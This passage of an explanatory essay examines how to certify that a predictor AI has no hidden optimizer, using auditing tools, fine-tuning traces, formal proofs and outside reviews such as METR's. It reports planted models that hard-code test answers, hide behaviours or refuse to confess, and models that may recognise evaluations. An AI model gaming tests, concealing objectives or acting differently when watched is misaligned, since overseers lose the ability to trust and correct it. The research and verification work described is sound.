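The first four rows require no access to the inside of the model. Tools that do require it helped only in some cases. Five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then learned from edited answers not to confess. The same tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points when training had penalized confessions more directly.

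Some successes don't show in the averages. In one group of models, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. However, it found the bias in 15 runs each with two of the prompting tools.

Sometimes the tool found good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty misled the investigator, because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, so a stronger one would probably make better use of the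 same tools.

A tool that fails in 42% of runs at its best is poorly suited to certifying a predictor. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Every model tested had a planted behaviour, and the investigator was told to identify it, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

Most of the behaviours are also simpler than hidden optimizers. For example, a model can flatter every user without choosing its words for their effects. Nobody has measured how often these tools would find a process that computes the effects of a forecast and uses them to choose which forecast to give.

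### Do planted objectives resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant an objective by fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model further training on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that this leaves traces almost anywhere in the model's activity. They ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

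δ = h(after) − h(before)

Although the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, translating δ into words for a model trained on false facts about baking gave a list that included "Culinary". Adding δ to a model's activations made it write text similar to its training examples. Across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights, an AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

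Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting that occurs because the fine-tuning examples all share a topic. Removing the difference made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. Mixing in ordinary text during fine-tuning removed most of the traces but sometimes made the model learn the planted behaviour less well.

Planted cases are therefore probably easier to find than natural ones, so a detector's success rate on them is likely to overstate how well it finds natural ones. The method also needs a version of the model from before it acquired the objective. Bengio and colleagues want to train the Scientist AI's Predictor from random weights, so it would have no such version. Researchers could compare checkpoints from different stages of training, but the network learns many things between any two checkpoints,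 and an unwanted objective would be only one of the differences.

Researchers could make their planted cases more realistic by training a predictor from the start with a small incentive to influence events, alongside its ordinary data. This would take far more compute than fine-tuning. Networks can also come to evade a detector that used to work, so a success rate measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

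### Proving a property from the weights

A mathematical proof can, in principle, cover every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved such results for very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to return the largest. It has one layer, one attention head, no MLP, and 32 activations per token. The researchers trained 151 of these transformers, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

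They first worked out how the networks do this. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, then copies what it attends to. For the input 12, 40, 41, 7, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so the network answers 41.

The theorem they wanted has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

Here M is the network, t is a random input and l is the correct answer. In this case, the function f scores the network's answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the theorem guarantees that the network's accuracy is at least b. The researchers wrote programs that calculate b from the weights and proved that the result is a valid lower bound for any network of this design.

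The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works, but it is infeasible for larger networks. A shorter proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so it can check combinations of at most three different numbers instead of every possible input. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with the simplified explanation and assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

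| Proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of up to three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs need more understanding, and that more faithful explanations give better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two later papers on the method, recommends using it to grade explanations from other interpretability methods. It argues that a precise and accurate explanation should lead to a tight bound, and a simple one to a short proof.

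The guarantees get worse because a proof has to assume that the parts nobody can explain combine in the most harmful way possible. If a network had 100 unexplained parts, each able to shift a score up or down by 1, random shifts would mostly cancel and typically total about 10. But if nothing were known about how the shifts combine, a proof would have to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge, and it matters even in a network with one layer. Some of their proof strategies guaranteed almost no accuracy. Another guaranteed 70.2%, but removing one refinement in how it handled the unexplained part lowered the guarantee to 34.9%.

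Ordinary testing is better than a proof for estimating average accuracy. A random sample of 30,000 inputs would estimate these networks' accuracy to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, while the 95.3% guarantee allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers. A proof is more useful for failures too rare to appear in a sample, but only if the bound is tight enough to exclude them, which would require an almost complete explanation of the network.

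To prove that a predictor has no hidden optimizer, researchers would need to write the function f as a formula. They can do this when the task is to find the largest number, but nobody has a formula for "selects its answers for their effects". Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, but researchers disagree about whether the fully trained Sokoban network has one, even though they can read much of its algorithm. A definition based on effects would have to describe the world in which the effects occur. Better automated theorem provers would help to find a proof, but researchers would still have to define what to prove.

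A narrower property is easier to state. In the earlier example with two suppliers and a coin toss, let Q₁ be the predictor's answer when the coin lands heads and Q₂ its answer when the coin lands tails. An honest predictor should satisfy

|Q₁ − Q₂| ≤ 0.01

for every question in some defined set. Researchers could test this now and might one day prove it. But a predictor could pass for these suppliers and still shade its answers to influence a bank, a government or its own developers. They would have to choose the effects one at a time.

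### What an outside verifier would need

A developer has an incentive to conclude that its own predictor is safe, so an independent verifier would probably have to do at least some of this work. The verifier would need access to the weights, which patching, ablation and circuit tracing all require. It would also need to confirm that the deployed system has the same network, guardrail and instructions as the one it examined.

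The weights alone wouldn't show how the developers chose them. To find out whether they had picked a checkpoint by its error after release, as in the earlier bank example, a verifier would need records of which checkpoints existed, what data the developers used to compare them and when those data were collected. The verifier would also need training records to check the training-based argument for the Scientist AI, which applies only if the developers followed its rules.

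A verifier should also create its own controls. It could train copies of the predictor with various hidden objectives, mix them with clean copies, and have its auditors test them all without knowing which is which. This would measure how many hidden objectives the auditors miss and how often they wrongly flag a clean copy. The developer shouldn't know these objectives in advance, because it could then prepare for those tests.

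Every certificate would also need an expiry date, because updating the weights can change the mechanism that the verifier examined. Even brief further training changed how well Leela solved puzzles. If the weights stay the same, new users can still ask questions that the original test didn't cover, as with the regulator's questions about banks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has begun to do something similar for Anthropic's language models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive. The argument draws on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to cause problems, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and tests of the finished models.

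These kinds of evidence strengthen one another only if they can fail independently. Suppose each of three tests makes a hidden problem five times less likely. If their errors are independent, together they make it 125 times less likely. But if the model can recognize all three as tests, together they may be little stronger evidence than one. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that its models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

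In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of this argument. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

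A certificate based on a model's limited capabilities becomes harder to justify as models improve. A predictor good enough to advance science would presumably be capable of a great deal, so its certificate would have to depend on its internal structure or how it was trained.

The October review was also relatively lightweight, according to Jurkovic and colleagues, and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. They didn't examine the weights. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Access to the internal version still made a difference, because some examples that appeared only there led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

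METR has had other kinds of access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic provided extensive non-public data. In the second review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That review concerned how far AI speeds up AI research, so it doesn't show what METR would have concluded about misalignment with the same access.

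Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that in October, Anthropic also began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. According to Akinai, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. This arrangement would meet several of the needs described above, though a verifier of a scientific predictor would also have to train its own planted controls, which takes a lot of computing power.

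Access doesn't help much without a method for verifying claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing verification before there is anything definite to verify. Companies make few precise claims that outsiders could disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only better at such tests. The same objection would apply to the claim that a predictor contains no hidden optimizer until someone specifies what result would refute it.

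### How far could interpretability improve?

Barez and colleagues distinguish several research programmes within interpretability. The most ambitious aims to understand completely how a network works, and another aims only to build tools that help with particular safety tasks. Certifying that a predictor contains no hidden optimizer would require something close to complete understanding.

Some recent findings are encouraging. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Researchers at Anthropic independently found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts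 at once. If this holds for other models, researchers may be able to read networks directly more often and rely less on transcoders, which introduce errors. AI agents can do some of this reading, and have already recovered most of the known findings about a Sokoban network.

Knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to know what the network does with it. Taufeeque and colleagues could label most channels in the Sokoban network by watching them, but they had to study how the kernels connect the channels to find out how the network builds and erases routes. Labeling 90% of the neurons in a million-neuron model would also leave 100,000 unlabeled. And a label based on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly may miss a second function that it performs only on rare inputs, which matter most when ruling out a hidden optimizer.

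Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that current approaches will ever be reliable enough to show that a very capable system isn't deceptive, partly because it is hard to prove that something is absent (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). Nanda has the same doubt about testing behaviour alone, and recommends using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

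How much assurance a negative result adds depends on how likely a hidden optimizer was before the test. Suppose a detector finds 60% of hidden optimizers, never gives a false alarm, and finds nothing in a predictor. If the probability of a hidden optimizer was 50% before the test, it is 29% afterwards; if it was 1%, it falls to 0.4%. If a second detector with the same detection rate also found nothing, the 0.4% would fall to about 0.16% if the two detectors' misses were independent, but would not change if they missed the same cases. A sound argument about training could justify a low starting probability, but the argument for the Scientist AI depends on quantities that nobody has measured yet.
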